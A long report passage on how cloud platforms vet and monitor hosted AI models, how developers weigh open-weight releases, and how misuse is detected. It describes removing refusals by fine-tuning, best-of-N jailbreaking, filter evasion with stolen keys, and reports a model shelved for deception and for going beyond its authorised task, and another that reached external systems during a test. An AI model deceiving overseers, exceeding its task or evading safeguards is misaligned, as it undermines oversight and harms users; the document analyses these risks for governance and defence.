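In Foundry, the review depends more on who sells the model than on whether its weights are public. Microsoft sells Grok, xAI's proprietary model, directly, so Grok goes through Microsoft's internal review. Microsoft also holds customers to xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI can enforce itself. Claude is also proprietary, but it is in the partner group, where providers typically do the validation. According to Microsoft's description, Microsoft reviewed the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 itself, while Claude seems to have been listed largely on the basis of Anthropic's testing.

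Proprietary models may get less file scanning. In 2024, HiddenLayer did not scan those that Microsoft offered as a service, including OpenAI's, according to Dang. This is sensible because Microsoft gets OpenAI's models from OpenAI under a contract, so it is unlikely to install an impostor's upload by mistake.

A host can test a model's behaviour and check it for dangerous knowledge without seeing the weights, by sending prompts through the ordinary interface. A host that skips those tests has to rely on what the developer publishes about its own model, whether the weights are open or closed.

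### What other platforms disclose, and what they leave to customers

AWS called its Bedrock catalogue "curated" when it announced its December 2025 additions. It said it chose models based on customers' needs and advances in technology, and described no safety test that a model had to pass. This is only weak evidence about what AWS does, because companies rarely describe their full review procedure in a launch announcement. Google also calls its Model Garden curated, but that word alone doesn't show what Google tests.

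Users upload models to Hugging Face themselves, and a model can be online before anyone at the company has looked at it.

| Platform | What the platform checks | Who checks | Which models | Published results | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, models Microsoft sells directly | Risks, under an internal review; containers; some model files | Microsoft; HiddenLayer for file scans in 2024 | Review and container scans for the whole group; file scans for "highest-visibility" models | Risk documents, scan status and some benchmark scores; no red-team results in the R1 announcement | Lawful use, choice of model, filters and testing the finished product |
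| Foundry, partner and community models | Some model files; providers typically do the rest | Mostly the provider | File scans for "highest-visibility" models | Scan status; benchmark scores for a selection | The same, plus deciding whether to trust the provider |
| Amazon Bedrock | No test described in the December 2025 announcement; user guides not examined | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | None in the announcement | Privacy, checks for bias and monitoring of results |
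| Google Model Garden | Current documents not examined | Documents not examined | Documents not examined | Documents not examined | Documents not examined |
| Hugging Face | Uploads that raise concerns, as of 2023; current scanning documents not examined | Staff, often after complaints | Models that attract attention | Some decisions and removal requests | Making sure that an upload is genuine |

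Microsoft expects customers to read the documentation and put suitable safeguards in place for every model in Foundry. Under its general guidance, Microsoft shares responsibility with customers for the design, tuning and integration of models on services of this kind, while customers must set their own rules for how staff use AI. Microsoft also recommends testing a model as part of the complete product. The homework company, for example, would need to test its app with its own instructions and filters switched on, because a model can behave differently in the app than on a benchmark.

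### Reviewing models after they are online

On sites where anyone can upload a model, much of the review happens after publication. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied Hugging Face, the software-sharing site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai. They identified four practices: making models harder to access, enforcing licences, adding filters, and developing rules in public. Most of their evidence dates from 2023, and the sites may have changed their rules since.

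Hugging Face had no suitable policy when it faced its first major controversy. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, uploaded GPT-4chan, an open model he had fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for hate speech. He had used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try it with a click. The staff eventually blocked all access because they could not find a licence or form of gating that would limit the model to research.

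A site can disable a model's demonstration, hide the model from search results or require users to log in. Gorwa and Veale call such obstacles "friction". GitHub seems to have required a login for a face-swapping tool in 2018 and dropped the requirement the following year. Friction may deter a curious visitor, but anyone who gets past it can download the files and run them elsewhere. Sites that ask for contact details often don't verify them, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that this could be "friction theatre".

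Removing a model doesn't always keep it off a platform. In 2019 GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, software that generated fake nude pictures of women, after its creator withdrew the original. Several copies still seemed to be available on GitHub in autumn 2023.

A site can cite a licence as a reason to remove a model, but this also lets outsiders set some of the site's rules. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently generated audio of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing, citing the underlying software's licence, which prohibited religious and political activities. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub had received a similar demand from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the tools in question worldwide.

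Some licences are hard to apply consistently. For example, some that Hugging Face promotes ban realistic pictures of people unless the user declares the pictures synthetic, so the site has to decide what counts as realistic. A licence also doesn't stop someone from uploading a dangerous base model.

Civitai relied more on filters. It used Amazon's image-recognition software to look for sexual content, and people reviewed new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a child. The weakness was that uploaders seemed to mark the models themselves, and someone making abusive images has good reason not to. The news site 404 Media found that Civitai hosted both models of celebrities and models for making pornography, and that users could easily combine the two. After Civitai tightened its rules, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models before the site could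 delete them.

Public debate has sometimes produced better rules. In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then shared a draft policy, took comments and adopted a narrower rule aimed at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. Hugging Face's executives argued about GPT-4chan in public, and the model's creator could reply. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a large site can discuss every controversial model this way. When Hugging Face removed the Xi Jinping models, it also removed their discussion pages.

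## How do developers decide whether to release a model's weights?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a proprietary model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. In August, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It could not reverse that release in the same way, because it had no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they had downloaded. By the time the paper was written, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

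A developer can release a model's weights later but can't undo a release, so one that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait. But while it waits, researchers and small companies go without the model. Nobody can prove a model harmless, so a developer that waited for certainty would never release any weights.

### Testing the versions that others will make

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can test roughly what its customers will use before launch, with the filters and account checks in place. People who download weights may remove those safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose.

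The damage can also be accidental. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, so a hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters may make it less safe without noticing. They also point out that most people couldn't alter a large model themselves, but one capable team can do it and upload the result for everyone else.

Until recently, developers usually tested only the model as released. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests.

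### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained copies of it to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it further in each field, adding a web browser because earlier work had shown that browsing raises biology scores.

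OpenAI judges severe risks under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed its proprietary model o3 below that level, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with it. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

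| Biology test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
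| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in procedures that are not online | Worse | Significantly better |

The model scored below the 54% of a strong human expert on ProtocolQA, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

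The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. On harder, held-back puzzles, the model improved by less than the margin of error and still trailed o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

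OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the model. The first was that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*. The second concerned marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned version, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add a little risk in biology.

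If anything, that comparison overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so their worst cases are probably more dangerous than their scores suggest. The test may still have missed some of gpt-oss's capabilities. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and none of the puzzles involved a real, undiscovered software flaw. The weights will also still be available in later years, when attackers will have better tools.

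OpenAI invited outside criticism of the method before the release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the outcome in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as adopted, and the ninth is presumably a request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR calls partially addressed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had internal thresholds for biology, fixed in advance, which it did not share. METR describes o3 as close to the High level, so a score below o3's is less reassuring than it sounds, and outsiders can't tell how far below High gpt-oss was.

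The review was also narrow, because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an early draft of the research at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. Even so, OpenAI has disclosed much more about its decision to publish weights than most developers have about theirs.

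Thinking Machines, an American start-up, followed a similar method with its Inkling models in July 2026. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested the models before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. Both companies based their decisions partly on comparisons with models others had already released. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider the absolute level of danger, because a series of releases that each add a little danger could bring open-weight models to High.

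### How Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026, worse at hacking before releasing it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the text the model learned from and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

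The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the predecessor had scored 33%. Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes proprietary models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so an open-weight model can be the best hacking tool ever available for download and still fall short of it. OpenAI applied a stricter test to gpt-oss by also asking how far it went beyond other open-weight models.

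Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody else can repeat it or judge how hard the tasks were. The scores also cover only the model as released, and Moonshot has reported nothing that shows whether further training on cyber data would restore the lost skill. Extra cyber training barely helped gpt-oss because that model's failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Kimi K3.1 Pro may instead be a capable general programmer that lacks some specialised knowledge, in which case the training could help it much more.

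The weights came out on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so outside researchers can now test this themselves.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Filtering the training data is still one of the most promising defences for open weights, because it is hard to extract knowledge that a model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks.

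How well filtering works depends on the subject and how thorough the filter is. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce lasting gaps in knowledge when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, the case Moonshot chose, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps heavily with what defenders need.

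Filtering training data also has drawbacks. One filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. A model with a search tool can also look up the information its developer filtered out.

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards into a finished model that would cost almost as much to remove as retraining the model. Tse and colleagues report that, so far, a small amount of further training has often removed them. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have tended to hide it instead, and some evaluations have overstated how durable safeguards were. One newer idea, shown only on small models, is to keep dangerous abilities in separate modules that the developer withholds at release. Another, which nobody has demonstrated on a frontier model, is to encrypt the weights so that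 the model runs only with authorisation.

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make this expensive. That would still help, because fewer people could afford to do it. But for now a developer has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals and base its decision on what the model can do without them.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

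In November 2026 Tse and colleagues set out a procedure for making this decision. It has six stages:

1. Risk identification: working out how an open release could lead to misuse or accidents.
2. Risk thresholds: deciding in advance how much risk would be unacceptable.
3. Risk analysis: testing the model, including altered versions, against those thresholds.
4. Risk evaluation: placing the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how the developer may release it.
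5. Risk mitigation: reducing the risk, mostly before release.
6. Risk governance: assigning responsibility within the developer and among the companies that adapt or host the model.

The thresholds depend on four things. The deployment environment is where people run the model and who supervises its use. The threat source is who or what might cause harm, such as a criminal or a badly integrated system. The enabling capability is what the model makes possible, which for open weights means what a well-resourced attacker could make it do by fine-tuning it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance because DNA synthesis companies screen orders.

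The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much of that risk society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula, so the developer must judge all four together. They expect open-weight models to cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than proprietary ones, because more people can alter them and fewer can supervise them.

Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. A model might be acceptable in a country with well-maintained computer systems but not in one without them, and publishing the weights releases it in both. The developer would presumably have to plan for the less protected country, though Tse and colleagues do not say so.

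A developer may release a green model in full if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone had removed its safeguards. The developer should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages. A red model stays unreleased until the developer has re-evaluated it.

Tse and colleagues ask that, before release, developers filter the training data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. This difference tends to increase as models get larger. They also ask for simulated attacks on the weights, auditors with full access, and new tests whenever the developer changes the data, the training method or the model's tools. Finally, they ask developers to publish detailed documentation with the weights.

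Tse and colleagues can ask much less of developers once the weights are released. Developers can put identifying marks in the weights to help trace copies, though a determined user can defeat these. They can monitor altered versions that people post publicly, and look for patterns of abuse on similar proprietary services that might also be occurring unseen with the released model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has added up to more risk than any one of them suggested.

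Tse and colleagues call on hosts and model hubs to do much of the remaining work by checking who their users are and monitoring use. Yellow-zone models depend on this help, but a developer that has published weights under a permissive licence can do little if a host declines. The framework is also voluntary, and Z.AI has an interest in rules that allow its own open-weight releases.

### Releasing in stages

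Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can learn more about the model beforehand by offering it as a hosted service. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people would use the model's abilities for harm. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the full weights only when its safety evaluations were complete.

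Thinking Machines proposes that developers offer a hosted fine-tuning service as a step between ordinary access and full release. Customers can adapt the model with their own data, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access. This gives the developer some idea of what people will do when they can change the model, which it can't learn from a service that only answers questions. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it stands to gain if others adopt the idea.

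Thinking Machines did not take Inkling itself through these public stages. The weights were on Hugging Face at launch, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. It argues that neither model is at the frontier and that it will need to change its approach as its models get closer.

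The stages can also be very short. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, which left defenders little time to act on what testers found. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking skills. Four days before the weights were due, Park (2026) reported in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that the institutes had found it the strongest open-weight model for cyber operations, with no safeguards against offensive use. Moonshot kept to its date and had some grounds for doing so, since a British test put the model's cyber skills far behind those of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

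Developers have no agreed rule for moving a model from one stage of release to the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety, not on ideology or precedent. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify the next step or what should halt it, and plans to publish more detail. Until developers commit to such conditions, a staged release may only delay full release by a short time.

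### What a closed developer can still do

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a proprietary model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it without checking back. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other how it reported its actions. It had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

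An open-weight developer could have shelved a model in the same way, but it has less control over a model after release. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra and found the problem a month later, it could have restricted, patched or replaced the model for every customer. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who doesn't install it can still run the old one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

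A closed model can still cause harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal cyber test in August, and that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's account of why it held GPT-6.1 Astra back, because they can't examine the model to check whether the decision was right or whether the company's released models have the same faults.

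### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them lets anyone check whether a model behaves as its developer claims, without asking permission. A developer that keeps its weights closed can reply that it can also give auditors full access, and that it is better to find a flaw before release than after. But a developer that picks its own auditors can also limit what they examine and publish, as OpenAI did with METR. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that public scrutiny works only if people with the right skills look for problems and somebody acts on what they find.

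Some research on how models work requires access to their internal numbers, which a hosted service doesn't provide. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open models. A cautious developer could offer the same access to approved researchers, and much of this work may not need the most capable model. But approval tends to favour established institutions, and an unknown student with a good idea could more easily download a model than persuade a company to share one.

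Both sides say their approach helps defenders. Moonshot says that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small water company that can't send its code to an outside service might find such a model very useful. But attackers get the same model on the same day, and they need only one unpatched system, while defenders have to fix all of theirs. Thinking Machines, which favours openness, says the net effect is uncertain. Its example of helping defenders is Project Glasswing, a closed programme in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The programme gave its members a head start that they would not have had if the weights had suddenly been released, but it was unlikely to include a small water company.

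Releasing a model's weights also affects who controls the technology. If only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them, in which countries and for what. Open weights weaken that control and let people adapt a model to a language or profession that a large developer has neglected. But few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3, so much of the power passes to cloud companies and other well-funded organisations. The cost of hardware also holds back attackers, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from groups with substantial resources. Still, many companies sell access to Kimi K3, so a customer turned away by one could try another.

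## Who can see and stop misuse once a model is running?

Suppose someone asks a model to write software that steals passwords. If the model runs in the cloud, the host's software may detect the request, and the host can close the account. If it runs on the person's own machines, nobody else will see the request. The model may still refuse, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

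The table compares four ways of running a model. The proprietary example is Claude Fable 5.1, and the open-weight one is MiniMax M2.5. The customer is the company that builds a product on the model.

| | Fable 5.1 from Anthropic | Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | MiniMax M2.5 on Bedrock | MiniMax M2.5 on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees prompts and answers? | Anthropic's software, and its reviewers if the software flags something | AWS's software and reviewers | AWS's software | Only the customer |
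| Who can filter them? | Anthropic and the customer | Anthropic, whose classifiers apply on every host, and the customer | The customer, with AWS's filters or its own | The customer |
| Who can suspend the account? | Anthropic | AWS; Anthropic can also have AWS withdraw the model | AWS | Nobody |
| Who can update the model? | Anthropic | Anthropic, through AWS | AWS, if it chooses to install a new version | The customer |
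| Who learns of an incident? | Anthropic | AWS, which may contact the customer | AWS, which may contact the customer | The customer, if it keeps logs and reads them |

The entries for hosted models are based on AWS's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own services, which outsiders can't easily check. Claude on Microsoft's Foundry does not fit the second column, because Anthropic runs the model there itself.

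### Filters

A filter checks each prompt before the model answers it and each answer before the user gets it. On Foundry, filters are on by default for language models that Microsoft runs as a serverless service, including open-weight ones. Microsoft rates text as safe, low, medium or high in four main categories, which include violence and hate but not hacking or weapons. By default, the filters block anything rated medium or above. Microsoft also checks by default for copyrighted material and for prompts that try to override a model's instructions.

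Customers can switch off the filters for a serverless model when they deploy it or later, but Microsoft lets only approved customers turn them off completely for OpenAI's models. A company can therefore remove the filters from an open-weight model with a single setting but has to apply before doing the same with GPT-5 mini.

A customer can also end up without filters by accident. Microsoft warns that filtering does not apply when an application reaches a serverless model through a programming interface other than the standard one. Under managed compute, where the customer rents the machines, the customer has to connect a separate paid filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety.

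AWS's equivalent on Bedrock is Guardrails, which customers have to set up themselves. The sample code in AWS's *Run MiniMax models on Amazon Bedrock* calls MiniMax M2.5 without it. AWS recommends its newer connection point for most uses of the model, but lists Guardrails among the features available through the older one. A customer who uses the newer one would have to add filtering as a separate step. They can do this with Guardrails, which AWS says can work with any model, including models outside Bedrock.

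When Amazon added gpt-oss to its cloud in August 2025, it said Guardrails "helps block up to 88% of harmful content". The figure seems to be the share of harmful material that the filters stopped in a test, but Amazon did not describe the test, define "harmful" or give the filter settings. "Up to" suggests that 88% was the best result, not a typical one. Even at that rate, 120 of every 1,000 harmful messages would get through. Amazon also gave no figure for harmless messages blocked by mistake. Without one, the 88% means little, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

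Filters also help only while they are turned on. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* describes how GuardDuty, a separate security service, can flag a user who logs in from a new location and removes a company's Guardrails.

### From a suspicious prompt to a suspended account

Filters judge one message at a time. Hosts also run abuse detection, which looks for repeated misuse by the same account.

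For the models it sells directly, Microsoft uses software to look for signs of recurring abuse. If the software finds any, an AI model may review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, followed by an employee if necessary. Employees can read only material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who do the reviews also work there.

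Some customers can get approval for "modified abuse monitoring", under which Microsoft stores nothing for human review. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. If these checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review to avoid further limits.

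According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if the company's systems find a possible violation, AWS may first email the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. AWS treats images of child sexual abuse differently, and may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities.

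Customers have to follow the developer's rules as well as the host's. AWS tells public agencies to check each developer's acceptable-use policy before building anything, because the policies differ on uses such as facial recognition and predictive policing. Some of these limits are absolute, but a developer may waive others on request. An open-weight model with a permissive licence may have few such limits, so more of the restrictions on its use come from the host's terms.

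A cloud account also identifies the company that pays, not the person who types. The homework company may have thousands of pupils behind one account. If one of them keeps asking how to make explosives, AWS sees the requests coming from the company, and the company may lose access. To find the pupil, the company needs its own logins and logs. AWS divides responsibility for incidents similarly. It handles those in Bedrock itself, and customers handle those on their own side.

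### The terms for Claude and OpenAI's models

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell through Bedrock and Foundry, but the arrangements for monitoring are quite different:

| Model and platform | What the operator keeps to detect abuse | Who may read it | Does the developer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Nobody | No |
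| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS mentions only automated checks | No |
| gpt-oss on Bedrock | Nothing; AWS exempts it from the rule for OpenAI's other models | Nobody | No |
| Claude on Foundry | Flagged content; for Fable, everything for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | Yes |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | A sample of content that shows signs of abuse | Microsoft staff | No |

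Users of gpt-oss can ask for the same things as users of OpenAI's other models, so the exemption for gpt-oss can't mean that the model is harmless. AWS seems to retain data mainly when a model's developer wants it to. It says it carries out human review only for models whose developers require it, and nobody has imposed such a condition on gpt-oss.

When Fable launched in June 2026, AWS required customers using it on Bedrock to agree that AWS would share their data with Anthropic. Some objected, and InfoQ (2026), a software news site, described how a company could block the data-sharing setting across all its accounts. AWS's *Data retention* now calls the setting "legacy" and says AWS shares no content with model developers; AWS's own staff read the content instead.

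Customers still have to consent to human review, and Bedrock rejects any request to Fable 5 or 5.1 from an account whose setting does not allow it. A customer can give permission for a single project, and this doesn't cause AWS to keep conversations with other models such as Opus 4.8. Two AWS pages differ slightly on what the company's staff may read. The abuse detection page mentions only flagged material, while the retention page says AWS may review any request.

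Anthropic kept other powers over Fable on Bedrock. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing an American export-control directive, InfoQ reported. Other Claude models stayed available. Anthropic acted for a legal reason, but a developer could make the same request in response to misuse. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

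Anthropic has a much more direct role on Foundry. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates the service itself, either on Microsoft's infrastructure or on its own. When the service runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, content flagged for Anthropic to review stays there, but safety scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. The Fable models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft says that Anthropic processes customers' data under Anthropic's terms, and that Microsoft gives Anthropic their contact details and amount of use.

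Before Claude joined the catalogue, Microsoft could say that it hosted every model on its AI platform itself, with no connection to the developers while the models ran. It still describes OpenAI's models this way, but the description no longer applies to the whole catalogue. Which company receives a customer's text can depend on the model, so customers have to check the terms for each one.

### What the developer of an open-weight model can see

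AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that belong to its Bedrock team, and AWS says the developers have no access to those accounts. A European manufacturer can therefore send its designs to MiniMax M2.5 on Bedrock without MiniMax receiving them. This is one of the main reasons to use a cloud host, especially for customers who would hesitate to send data to a developer in China.

It also means that MiniMax can't tell whether someone on Bedrock is using M2.5 to write phishing emails. Tse and colleagues list this loss of visibility among the risks of releasing weights, because a developer that can't observe misuse can't trace it or learn from it. A host can see much more, but it might not pass on what it finds. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said AWS might share anonymised results from its classifiers with developers. MiniMax could have used these to learn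 how often people tried to misuse its model, without seeing what anyone wrote. The newer version doesn't mention this.

For serverless models in its catalogue, Microsoft says it does not share prompts or answers with the model's developer but may share customers' contact details and how much they use the model. A developer might learn that a company in Leeds used ten million tokens in March without learning what the company used them for.

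OpenAI doesn't receive prompts from Bedrock or Foundry either, but it can watch people use the same models on its own service. If it finds a new way around a model's refusals there, it can supply its hosts with a fix. Moonshot can also learn from misuse on its own Kimi K3 service, but it can't make other hosts install a correction. A developer with no service of its own depends on outside researchers, news reports and whatever hosts decide to tell it.

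With self-hosting, detecting and stopping misuse falls to whoever runs the model. An honest company may watch more closely than any cloud provider would. A bank, for example, can record every prompt with the name of the employee who wrote it and ask the employee about it the same day. A criminal gang will keep no such records. Tse and colleagues add that a proprietary service can put a hidden mark in everything its model produces, which helps others identify fake pictures or text later. People who run a model themselves can leave the mark out.

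### Stolen keys to Microsoft's cloud

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using its Azure OpenAI service to make content that broke its rules. The requests carried valid access keys, which Microsoft found had been stolen from paying customers. That December it filed a lawsuit in Virginia accusing a group of building software that let others use the stolen keys to make pictures with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and get round the service's filters. Microsoft cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the accused, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

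Microsoft could act because the pictures were generated on its own machines, so it held the evidence even though OpenAI had developed the image generator. It could cancel the keys at once, but finding and naming people took months. If the group had run an open-weight image model on its own computers, it would have needed no keys, and Microsoft would have had nothing to detect.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Such misuse is hard to spot from a single request, because the request seems to come from a legitimate company. Shorter-lived credentials can limit the damage. For the Mythos models on Foundry, Anthropic tells customers to sign in with identity tokens instead of a fixed key. These tokens typically expire after an hour.

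### Monitoring and confidentiality

A host that checks each message and then deletes it can protect its customers' secrets, but it will miss attacks that are spread over many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that the model will answer one of them. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 works is:

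1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

Each request on its own looks like a minor failed attempt, but anyone with the whole log would see 300 of them from the same account. Anthropic says attackers can also split espionage and extortion campaigns into tasks that look innocent separately, which is why it keeps all Fable conversations for 30 days. It says that its staff can't read them by default, that only a few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a log the reviewers can't alter records each access.

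Many customers still can't accept this. Some handle material that only certain people may legally see, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its clients and change their contracts. Logs can also leak, and the customer would bear much of the harm.

Microsoft sells Fable 5 to its customers but apparently held back its own employees' access while its lawyers considered the 30-day rule, according to ThreatCluster, which was summarising a report in The Verge. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant on Reddit who said that a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude through Foundry. Foundry had no European processing zone for Claude, and content flagged for review could leave Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic now says that flagged content stays on Microsoft's infrastructure for models hosted there, but it still offers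 no European zone. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the objection fits what Anthropic says it heard from regulated companies.

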